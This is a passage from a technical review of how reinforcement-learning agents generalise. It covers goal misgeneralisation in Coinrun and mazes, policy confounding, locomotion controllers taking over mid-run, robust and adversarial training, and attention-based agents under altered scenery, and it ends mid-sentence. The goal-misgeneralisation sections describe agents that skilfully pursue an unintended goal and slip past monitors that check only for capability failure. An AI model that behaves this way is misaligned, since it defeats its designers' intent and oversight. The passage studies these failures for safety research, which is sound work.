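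Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin after training to test whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or the right-hand end of the level. They trained a policy with PPO on 100,000 Coinrun levels for 200 million steps, using a version of IMPALA-CNN with no memory and no attention. In every training level, the coin lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. With 100,000 training levels, memorisation is unlikely to explain how the policy behaved once the coin was moved.

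In the test levels, the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a convolutional network that had memory. Their agent also ran to the end. It earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it probably collected coins only when it happened to run into them. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

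"Run to the end" could still mean moving right or moving to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the value estimate that PPO trains alongside the policy peaked just before the wall, and it did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The policy and the value estimate shared a convolutional network and learned from the same rewards, yet they came to depend on different cues, neither of which was the coin.

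### Losing a skill and misdirecting it

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can fail in new conditions. In a capability failure, the policy stops doing anything useful, for example by getting stuck or running into an enemy. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but earns little reward because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal.

They make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes:

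$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal R, averaged over possible goals. The second is its probability if the agent is following a fixed rule d for reacting to observations, averaged over possible rules. The weights η are prior probabilities. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low and the first probability is, on average, larger than the second. In a small grid world with scripted policies, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the diagnosis for Coinrun is based on watching what the agent does.

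Langosco and colleagues argue that the second kind of failure may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents. A delivery drone that loses control comes down nearby, but one that flies well towards the wrong place can travel a long way, avoiding every obstacle, and a monitor that checks for unstable flight won't detect the error. Capability failures are still serious, since a crash can kill someone.

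In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent that skilfully pursued the wrong goal scored far below random play. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, often in the company of a partner that already knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though its input included its past rewards.

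### Rewards that fit two goals

In every training level of the Coinrun experiment, a policy that goes to the coin and a policy that goes to the end of the level both earn a reward of 10, so the reward does not favor either policy.

Using a different network does not remove the ambiguity. A second designer might want an agent that goes to the end of the level and ignores the coin. This designer would create the same levels and give the same rewards as the first, so the same network, started from the same random numbers, would learn the same policy for both. Once the coin is moved, that policy will be wrong for one of the designers, wherever it heads first. A designer could build a network that favours coins in general, but that built-in assumption would be wrong for the second task.

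A network's design can make one of the goals easier to learn. Shah and colleagues write that which goal a model learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to find first, and on chance. For example, in another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

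Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of this was due to chance. They trained 100 agents in a simplified maze, varying only the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. When the agents could choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others chose the gem, and most remained competent at reaching their choice. Yellow is stored as a mixture of red and green, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of the difference to which of these colour channels an agent happened to use. In a further set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who tests one agent's preferences may therefore find that the next training run produces an agent with different ones.

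The preferences do have some structure. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them new. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape mattered more than colour, unlike in the yellow-gem test, and preferences learned for a first object persisted after training on a second. Brown and Young attribute the emphasis on shape to the CNN, the only kind of network they tested. An attention network might well have different preferences, but nothing in the rewards would make those preferences match the intended ones.

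### Adding levels that separate the goals

Changing the training data works better. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. With 2% of levels randomized, a policy that ignores the coin loses at most 0.2 of a possible average return of 10 during training, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agent learned. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

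The same remedy was slower to work in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and made the region larger step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer guaranteed a reward.

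Varying the coin's position is easy once someone has noticed that it matters. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating every such feature before deployment, because any training environment holds many things constant.

### Habits that break off the usual path

In Coinrun, the designers created the misleading pattern by putting every coin in the same place. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes policy confounding, in which an agent can create such a pattern by its own behaviour.

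Their main example is a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must then reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The signal appears only at the start, but the agent's input includes its past observations, so it can look the signal up later, and early in training it has to. Once it has settled on one path after a green signal and a different path after a purple one, it can tell from its location alone which signal it saw, so the network can stop using the signal without losing any reward.

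Suau and colleagues express this with the do-operator from the study of causation, which marks a variable that someone sets from outside. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the policy uses. Policy π confounds it if, for some state and action a,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same mismatch appears in the prediction of what comes next. Here R is the reward for one step. An agent that arrives at the green goal by its usual path always earns 1. If someone puts it there regardless of the signal, it earns 1 or −1, depending on a signal that it no longer uses.

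To test this, the researchers added ice that made the agent slide from one path to the other. The agent could also cross between the paths in the original maze, but it had stopped doing so. For agents trained with PPO, the return in the icy maze first rose during training and then fell as they settled into their preferred paths. DQN, which also trains on stored experience from earlier policies, continued to perform optimally on the ice, but its performance declined too when it stored only the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze but not in another, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door.

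An attention layer over past observations would make the starting signal easy to retrieve, but these agents already had those observations as input. They stopped using the signal because it didn't increase their reward on their usual paths.

### What attention could change

No one appears to have published a test that moves the coin for a self-attention policy. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a network applying pure attention to raw pixels did poorly in Coinrun, but that was the ordinary test on new levels, in which the coin stays in its usual place.

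In the closest direct test, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) gave agents a list of the objects on an Atari screen instead of pixels, with the objects' positions and the distances between them, then converted the trained policy into a decision tree that a person can read. In Pong, the tree moved the agent's paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation of 0.996. When the opponent was made invisible but kept playing, both the object-based agent and a CNN agent fell to the level of random play. This is closer to a capability failure than the moved-coin result was, because the agent had nothing to follow without the cue.

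A clean list of objects did not lead the policy to rely on the right one, but it made the mistake easy to find and fix. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list, and agents trained without it could play both versions of the game. People who understood Pong supplied the knowledge that the ball was what mattered.

Attention weights might also help a designer spot a wrong cue, but they are harder to read than a decision tree. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the ball and both paddles for the CNN agents in Pong, so these agents seemed to be playing for the right reasons. A large attention weight on the ball could mislead in the same way, since it shows that the network uses information about the ball but not what for. In Coinrun there may be no cue to find, because "keep moving right" doesn't depend on any particular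 object. Finding that a network tracks the right object also doesn't show that the network pursues it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified channels that track the cheese in a network that often goes to the corner anyway.

Attention-based networks can also be misled by ambiguous examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a transformer-based large language model, ten worked examples of asking for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?" before answering. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, but its examples fitted both the rule "ask for what is missing" and the rule "always ask something first".

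Attention may do harm if it makes a policy more skilful at pursuing a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better model of the world can help a policy that plans ahead to pursue such a goal more competently.

Another option is to change what training optimises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, ignoring it lowers average return by at most 0.01, but the regret in that level can be as high as 10. In grid worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than domain randomisation, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest expected regret. They also need at least some levels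 that separate the two goals. The original Coinrun training set has none, so going to the end of the level has no regret there.

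## Simulated walking and balancing controllers in unfamiliar states and altered physics

Controllers for simulated robots usually receive joint angles and velocities instead of an image, so they have no background to memorise. Most of their reward comes from moving forward and staying upright. They still fail outside their training conditions, and some fail even when the robot, the floor and the reward are the same as in training.

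### Taking over from another policy

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested whether a trained policy can take over from another mid-run. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four simulated robots: the human-shaped Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each agent made 200 runs, and the researchers took five states from each of its best 100. Every state was recoverable, since the first agent had gone on from it to a high return. The researchers started the other agents from those states and counted how often the robot fell.

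Ten humanoid agents trained with PPO fell an average of 3.9% of the time in their own runs, but 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents that differed only in random seed. The table gives failure rates in percent for PPO and for SAC, an algorithm that also rewards a policy for varying its actions.

| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, other PPO agents' states | SAC, own states | SAC, other SAC agents' states |
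|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9 | 81.6 | 0.9 | 38.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.0 | 70.1 | 0.8 | 26.9 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 56.5 | 0.4 | 32.6 |
| Ant | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The Ant robot is hard to tip over, which probably explains why its agents coped. On the other robots, Lan and colleagues attribute SAC's lower failure rates to its extra exploration.

While running, each Humanoid agent balanced by holding its upper body in a fixed posture that differed from agent to agent. A plot of the states that six agents visited showed almost no overlap between agents. An agent that takes over from another therefore has to move the robot from an unfamiliar posture into its own without falling.

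Once a policy finds a gait that works, it repeats that gait in every episode, so nearly all its data come from a narrow range of states. Training continues to adjust the network's weights, which also changes the actions the policy would take outside that range, but no reward corrects those changes. The policy can therefore lose a recovery that it learned while it was still stumbling. A policy can also get stuck in a narrow range of states before it performs well. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), an agent learning to make a humanoid stand up, with no resets between attempts, spent long periods in one small region of states. Random resets made exploration much easier.

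*Breaking Habits* (2025) calls the missing ability out-of-trajectory generalisation and cites the relay results as evidence of policy confounding, the habit-forming process that Suau and colleagues described. The results may reflect policy confounding, but the experiment doesn't show that the agents relied on a misleading cue, and lack of practice would explain the falls just as well.

The agents' own value estimates gave some warning. SAC agents on Humanoid estimated an average of 590 for their own states, 305 for other SAC agents' states from which they went on to succeed, and 103 for those from which they fell. The last two ranges overlap heavily, so this would make an unreliable alarm, but Lan and colleagues found a use for it in training. Their method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, works as follows:

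1. During training, store states from which the agent earned high rewards over the next 50 steps.
2. Start some of the new episodes from a stored state instead of the usual starting pose.
3. To choose that state, draw five candidates and take the one with the lowest current value estimate, which is likely to be one that the agent has forgotten how to handle.

This method cut the SAC failure rate on other SAC agents' Humanoid states from 38.0% to 5.8%, with no loss of return in ordinary tests. Choosing stored states at random reduced it only to 19.7%. Starting episodes from the states of one other trained agent raised the rate to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent, while using sixteen other agents lowered it to 13.2%. The method needs a simulator that can restart from any stored state, and a real robot can't be restarted this way.

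None of these agents used attention, but the remedy changed only the training data. An attention network trained in the usual way would learn from the same narrow range of states.

### Bad solutions behind a good average

A policy with a high average return can also have starting states from which it never succeeds. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) looked for such states in two standard benchmarks. The controller must swing up a pendulum in one and a pole hinged to a moving cart in the other, then hold it upright.

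They call a run of N steps a persistent solution if it stays away from the target state ŝ throughout, meaning that

$$\lVert \hat{s} - s_j \rVert > \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } 0 \le j \le N,$$

where s_j is the state at step j and ε is a chosen tolerance. If the run also returns exactly to an earlier state, it will repeat forever, because the simulator and the controller are both deterministic. The pendulum then swings round the same loop indefinitely and never settles upright.

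To find these runs, an evolutionary search looks for starting states that lead to the largest total penalty. A simulation alone can't establish that a loop exists, since rounding errors might create a false one. For each candidate loop, the researchers write equations that hold exactly when every state leads to the next and the last leads back to the first. They then show that a version of Newton's method moves all points in a small region around the candidate closer together, which guarantees that the region contains exactly one true loop. The computer keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number, so the proof accounts for rounding error.

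Cyranka and colleagues tested deep networks trained by reinforcement learning, small networks trained to imitate them, and short formulas, which engineers often prefer because they are readable. They also changed how the simulator computes motion, using a different numerical scheme or a shorter time step, without changing the physics. On the pendulum in the original simulator, one published formula had an average return of −150, almost the same as the deep network's −149. With a different numerical scheme and the same time step, the formula's return fell to −703, while the deep network's was −138. They proved that under the new scheme, the formula can keep the pendulum in a loop that never reaches the upright position. For another formula, with an average return of −207, they proved that such a loop exists in the original simulator.

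The deep networks did better but still had bad solutions. On the cart and pole, with the time step halved, the search found a start from which a deep network with a high average return let the cart and pole reach ever greater speeds. The researchers had switched off the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves its track, so an ordinary test would have cut this run short. They could not prove the exact penalty of such runs for the deep network, because the error bounds grew too wide, but the proofs do show that a controller with a good average return can still fail permanently. The search looks for the worst case, so it doesn't measure how often a random start would lead to such a failure.

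### What robust training assumes

Zhao and colleagues distinguish noise, which changes at every step, from differences in context, such as a heavier leg. Researchers can prepare a policy for either in several ways, and all of them require guessing what will change.

Domain randomisation trains a policy for the best average return over random variations of the simulator. Engineers commonly use it to prepare policies for real legged robots. The method relies on the designer to choose the right features to vary and wide enough ranges. For example, a policy trained only with different masses has had no practice with a slow motor. If the policy can't detect the robot's current mass, it must also use actions that are tolerable for all the masses but may not be the best for any of them.

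Adversarial training replaces random changes with harmful ones. One version alters what the policy observes. Let Q(s, a) be the network's estimate of the return from action a in state s, let a* be the action it prefers in s, and let B(s) be the set of observations within a small distance of s. SA-DDQN, a method of this kind for policies with a fixed list of actions, adds the penalty

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

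to the training loss, where c is a constant. The penalty is positive if some small change to the observation would make another action look better than a*. It assumes that the coming change will be small in every sensor reading or pixel. In RARL, the adversary is a second network that learns to push the robot off balance. RAP uses a whole population of such adversaries, to stop the policy from adapting to just one. Researchers have used adversarial training to defend Go programs as well.

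Distributionally robust training optimizes the policy for the worst case among all physics models whose predictions lie within a distance ε of the simulator's. A small ε gives little protection, while a large one can make the policy so cautious that it hardly learns the task.

### How returns fall as the physics changes

In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) start with a small ε and increase it as the policy learns to cope. They judge progress by how much return the policy would lose if ε grew slightly. In their tests, they multiplied each physical constant by a random factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ at the start of every episode. The table gives average returns at δ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for policies trained with PPO. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner.

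| Training | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,468 / 856 / 386 | 1,625 / 915 / 611 | 1,083 / 562 / 416 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,717 / 1,083 / 448 | 642 / 503 / 368 | 540 / 383 / 313 |
| Fixed, large ε | 1,517 / 998 / 478 | 477 / 393 / 293 | 529 / 394 / 267 |
| Gradually widened ε | 2,339 / 1,602 / 935 | 2,015 / 1,078 / 636 | 1,280 / 654 / 474 |

Every method loses return on every robot as δ grows, and sensor noise has the same effect. On HalfCheetah, raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the return from 1,280 to 175 for ordinary training, from 1,397 to 242 for domain randomisation, and from 2,185 to 546 for the widened ε.

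Widening ε gives the highest return throughout the table, mostly because the policy starts with a higher return. Between δ = 0.1 and 0.5, this policy lost 68% of its return on Walker2d and 63% on Hopper, compared with 62% on each for ordinary training. Widening ε led to a clearly smaller percentage loss only on HalfCheetah (60% against 74%). Domain randomisation lost just 43% on Walker2d but scored far below ordinary training at every level of δ. As with the Procgen games, a small percentage drop can simply reflect a low starting return.

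Satheesh and colleagues write that all their comparison methods treated ε as the condition to vary. Their version of domain randomisation therefore seems to have randomised only ε, not masses or friction, so its poor results are weak evidence about the usual method.

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *safe-control-gym*, a benchmark that lets researchers disturb a simulated cart-pole or drone in controlled ways. When the task was to balance the pole, PPO trained with randomly varied pole lengths coped better with new lengths than ordinary PPO. RAP, trained against an adversary that disturbed the motor, handled motor noise well but was less robust to a changed pole length. Each method helped with the kind of change it had trained on. Two controllers that used an approximate model of the physics seemed less sensitive to pole length than the reinforcement-learning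 policies, but were no better at handling motor noise.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) tested a wider set of disturbances on the same cart-pole, including steady pushes, brief jolts and periodic forces. Ordinary PPO was the most robust overall, ahead of RARL and RAP. RARL did best when white noise affected the motor, but the differences there were small. Adding noise during training mostly did not help, and with noisy sensors it reduced the return almost to zero.

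These results seem to conflict with the benefit of varying the pole length, but the two kinds of training differ. A new pole length changes how the cart-pole moves but leaves its sensors accurate, so the policy can still observe what is happening and respond. Sensor noise hides the true state, and a policy that sees only the current reading can't average out the noise. Glossop suggests another possible cause, that the network was too small to learn both the cart-pole and the noise. She also points out that her scoring averages over the length of a run, so a policy that falls quickly can score better than one that struggles for longer.

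### When adversarial training backfires

Training a policy to resist one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to another. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) compared ordinary policies with policies trained adversarially using SA-DDQN and a similar method, RADIAL. The policies played Atari games, so they received images rather than joint angles. She changed the brightness and contrast, rotated or shifted the picture slightly, blurred it, and added compression artefacts. Over a wide range of brightness settings, the adversarially trained policy lost nearly all of its score, while the ordinary policy lost almost nothing.

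Korkmaz attributes this to the kind of detail each change affects. Adversarial perturbations mostly add fine-grained patterns to an image, and training against them may leave a policy more vulnerable to coarser changes, such as changes in brightness. But the pattern didn't always hold. At one fixed setting for each change, nearly all the policies collapsed, however they were trained. With blurring in the game BankHeist, the reverse happened: the SA-DDQN policy lost 0.3% of its score and the ordinary one lost 98%. Her results support the claim that adversarial training can make a policy less robust to natural changes, but not that it always does.

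Lan and colleagues' relay tests provide related evidence from joint angles. They included PPO agents trained to resist perturbed observations. When these agents took over from ordinary PPO agents, they fell 63.2% of the time on Humanoid, compared with 81.6% for ordinary PPO, and 75.1% of the time on Walker2d, compared with 70.1%. Another agent's posture is much further from a policy's own states than the small perturbations used in training.

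Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, make a similar point using the cooking game Overcooked. They changed only how the kitchen was set up at the start, for example by leaving an onion on an empty counter. They argue that existing robust methods may not suit such changes because those methods assume other kinds of change. Training on the harmful starts may not work either, since an agent that earns no reward there has nothing to learn from. They therefore trained the agent to act in the altered kitchen much as it did in the original before returning to reinforcement learning.

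### Sums and differences as a rival to attention

The training methods above determine the conditions a policy practises in. A designer can also build in an assumption about how the policy should use its recent past, for example through attention over past observations. In *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks*, Char and Schneider (2023) instead borrowed such an assumption from the PID controller, a design more than a century old that is still widely used in industry.

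A PID controller keeps a quantity, such as the temperature of a boiler, at a target. If e_t is the error at step t and dt the length of a step, its action is

$$a_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i\, dt + K_D\, \frac{e_t - e_{t-1}}{dt},$$

where an engineer tunes the three constants K. The first term responds to the current error and the last to how fast it is changing. The sum deals with unknown physics. If an unexpected load holds a machine slightly off target, the sum keeps growing until the action cancels the load, even though the controller has no measurement of it.

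Char and Schneider built two networks on this idea. PIDE feeds the error, its sum and its rate of change into a small neural network. GPIDE also works on tasks without a target. It combines the differences between successive observations with past actions and rewards in several parallel units called heads. Some heads sum these inputs over time, some average them with more weight on recent steps, and some use attention.

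The researchers compared these with a transformer, a tuned PID controller and a GRU, a recurrent network that updates a memory at every step. In the first tasks, the controller pushed one or two masses held by springs to a target position. In a harder task, it regulated the plasma in a tokamak, a device for nuclear fusion. For this task, the researchers trained the controllers in a simplified simulator and then tested them in a more realistic one, based on a network trained on records from an actual tokamak. In the table, 0 and 100 mark the worst and best average return in each test environment.

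| Training → test | PID | GRU | Transformer | PIDE | GPIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mass, varied physics → varied | 45.6 | 100.0 | 92.6 | 69.9 | 93.0 |
| One mass, fixed physics → varied | 36.6 | 0.0 | 53.7 | 34.9 | 29.6 |
| Two masses, varied physics → varied | 78.8 | 52.0 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 100.0 |
| Two masses, fixed physics → varied | 63.6 | 0.0 | 59.8 | 78.8 | 63.9 |
| Tokamak, one target, simple → realistic | 89.2 | 41.0 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 55.2 |
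| Tokamak, two targets, simple → realistic | 83.7 | 39.8 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 51.0 |

The transformer transferred best in the one-mass task, and PIDE transferred best in the two-mass task. The plain PID controller, which has no neural network, transferred best in both tokamak tasks. The GRU did well with one mass after training on varied physics, but without that training it had the lowest score in both mass tasks. GPIDE beat the transformer in three of the four transfer tests. Building in sums and differences does not guarantee good transfer, since PIDE scored zero in the tokamak tasks. PIDE also did poorly in the simple simulator.

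The short formulas that Cyranka and colleagues tested were also simple but transferred badly, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the PID controller's success. Those formulas used only the current state, while a PID controller also accumulates past errors.

In the ablation, using attention in every GPIDE head lowered the average score by 55% with two masses and by 39% on a set of simulated walking robots with hidden positions or velocities, but barely changed it with one mass. Replacing the attention heads with more averaging heads, while keeping one head that sums, raised the score on the same two harder tasks by 5% and 11%, respectively. In the walking tasks, the attention weights poorly approximated the average that favours recent steps.

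This may be because attention weights always sum to 1, so attention can average past values but not add them up. If the error stays at 0.1, the sum of the errors is 1 after 10 steps and 10 after 100 steps. The weighted average is 0.1 both times, so it doesn't show how long the error has lasted.

On the walking robots, GPIDE averaged 63 and a transformer trained with the same algorithm averaged 8, on a scale where 0 is the score of a policy without memory and 100 is the score of one that observes everything. The physics did not change in those tests, so they measure how well each network infers hidden quantities, not how robust it is. Char and Schneider don't expect GPIDE to suit tasks where an agent must remember a single event, such as having picked up a key. Attention might do better on those tasks because it can give one past moment nearly all the weight.

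## Image-based agents shown altered scenery

An image gives a policy many more irrelevant features to rely on than a list of joint angles does. In the experiments below, researchers trained agents on images from a racing game, simulated robots or Atari games, then changed the colours, textures or backgrounds. In most of the tests the physics and the reward stayed the same, so the policy only had to ignore the visual change. Low attention weights for irrelevant inputs should help most with this kind of change.

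### Choosing ten patches by vote

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent that throws away almost the whole image. Their main test was CarRacing, a game in which the agent steers a car around a randomly generated loop of road, seen from above. Visiting every tile of the road earns 1,000 points in total, and each step costs 0.1, for up to 1,000 steps. An average of 900 counts as solving the game. The agent chooses its action as follows:

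1. Shrink the screen to 96 by 96 pixels and slide a window of 7 by 7 pixels across it, four pixels at a time. This gives 23 positions in each direction, or 529 overlapping patches.
2. Multiply the 147 colour values in each patch by learned matrices to get a query and a key of four numbers each.
3. Compute the attention weights between all pairs of patches, which gives a table A with 529 rows and 529 columns.
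4. Add up each column to get the importance of patch j,

$$\text{importance}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{529} A_{ij}.$$

5. Keep the ten most important patches and pass their positions to a recurrent network with 16 units, which outputs the action.

Each row of A sums to 1, so it works like a single vote that one patch divides among all the patches. The average patch receives one vote in total. The attention layer has no value vectors because it only selects patches. Unlike ordinary softmax attention, this agent cuts off 519 of the 529 patches completely. It keeps only the positions of the other ten, so the recurrent network receives 20 coordinates and no information about what the patches contain.

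Gradient methods can't easily train a network that sorts and discards, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. It tests 256 sets of weights at a time, scores each over 16 races, and draws the next sets closer to those that scored best. The agent still learns from reward, but without the gradients that deep reinforcement learning normally uses. CMA-ES also stores how each pair of weights varies together, which suits only small networks. This takes a table of about 13 million numbers for this agent's 3,667 weights, and would take about 200 billion for the 445,955 weights of the PPO agent in the same paper.

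### Altered tracks

Tang and colleagues then changed the game without retraining the agent. They lightened or darkened the road and the grass by random amounts, covered the sides of the screen with black bars, or placed a red blob at a fixed position relative to the car. The table gives average scores over 100 races for one trained agent of each kind. The "evolved network" is a much larger network trained by a genetic algorithm. The "world model" agent first learns to compress and reconstruct images, and a small controller acts on the compressed version.

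| Agent | Original | New colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| Evolved network | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

The attention agent never lost more than about 5% of its score, while PPO lost 42% with new colours and 29% with the side bars. But with the red blob, the most like a distracting object of the three changes, PPO lost only 10 points and the attention agent lost 16, so that test shows no real difference in robustness between them.

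With new colours, PPO scored 505 on average, with a standard deviation of 464. Scores in this game range from about −100 to a little over 900, so a spread that wide means PPO drove some tracks almost perfectly and failed almost completely on others. It could probably still recognise the road in some colours but not in others.

The world model did worst with the bars and the blob. Tang and colleagues suggest that a network trained to reconstruct images has to encode the scenery whether or not it matters for driving, so new scenery distorts everything the controller receives. The world model also failed in a second game, in which the agent dodges fireballs in a room. Its score fell from 959 to below 250 each time the researchers raised the walls, changed the floor or added a patch of text. The attention agent scored 1,125 in the original room and at least 934 in the altered versions.

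### What else differed

This attention agent was robust to these changes, but the results don't show that attention was the reason, because the agent differed from the PPO agent in several other ways.

One difference is evolution, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the evolved network also trained without gradients and lost almost half its score when the colours changed. Another difference is size, as the PPO agent has about 120 times as many weights, and a smaller network has less capacity to store accidental details of its training images. Tang and colleagues did not test a CNN of similar size, so size remains a possible explanation.

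The most important difference may be that the attention agent discards the contents of its patches. Its controller receives only coordinates, so new colours can affect the driving only by changing which ten patches the agent selects. Any method of reducing an image to a few useful points might give the same protection. Tang and colleagues compare their design to spatial softmax, an existing technique that turns the output of a CNN into a set of point coordinates. Testing an agent that fed such points to the same small controller would show how much the self-attention contributes, but the paper doesn't include this test.

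### A second road, a cat and random noise

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes were "catered to attention-based methods". They did not alter the objects the agent needs to find, and they expected that if those objects were altered, their agent might do as badly as the others, or worse.

The researchers also report changes that made the agent fail. When they drew a second road beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake one. When they replaced the grass with online videos, it stopped and focused on a cat with a white belly. With random noise as the background, it scored −58. If it used all 1,000 steps, it collected only about 42 points before time penalties, which corresponds to about 4% of the track.

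The vote itself seems to have caused this last failure. In the normal game, the patches with the most votes showed the red and white markers at bends, and those with almost none were nearly featureless. Favouring busy patches works for locating the road as long as the grass is plain, but a noisy background makes every patch of grass busy.

Training in the noise from the start improved the scores, to 452 for agents that kept five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. These agents still selected patches on the noise and never on the road. Since the controller receives the patches' positions, it could apparently learn to steer away from the noise, and more patches gave it a better outline of where the noise was. This strategy can work as long as the noise stays where it was in training.

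### An agent that ignores the order of its inputs

In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), Tang and Ha used attention to achieve a different kind of robustness. Their agent is permutation-invariant, which means its action does not change when its inputs are shuffled, for example by swapping two sensor cables.

In the new design, identical copies of one small network each receive a single input, such as one sensor reading or one image patch, along with the agent's previous action. Each copy outputs a key and a value. The queries are fixed and do not depend on the inputs. The attention layer's output therefore stays the same when two inputs are swapped, as it did for the pedestrian and the billboard in the braking example.

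No copy is given the identity of its sensor, so each must infer it from how its readings change after each action. This is why each copy also receives the previous action.

In the main test, Tang and Ha shuffled the inputs several times during an episode, and the agent carried on with its task. The tasks included balancing a pole from sensor readings and playing CarRacing from shuffled image patches. Here the robustness comes from the attention layer, because it follows from the attention formula, but it is only robustness to reordering. New scenery, unlike shuffling, introduces unfamiliar patches, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the agent can handle them.

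### Training on altered images

A simpler way to make a policy ignore scenery is data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. It resembles domain randomisation, except that it changes the images after the simulator has produced them. A weak augmentation might shift the picture by a few pixels. A strong one might blend it with an unrelated photograph, or pass it through a convolution with random weights, which changes the colours and textures but mostly keeps the shapes.

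Strong augmentation often makes reinforcement learning unstable. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, trace part of the problem to how value-based algorithms learn. These algorithms train an estimate, Q(s, a), towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the algorithm also alters the image of the next state, the target changes at random. For example, with a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, if the network values the next state at 50 under one alteration and 40 under another, the targets for the same action are 50.5 and 40.6.

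Their method, SVEA, computes the target q from the unaltered image only. It then trains the network to predict q from both the original image s and an altered copy τ(s):

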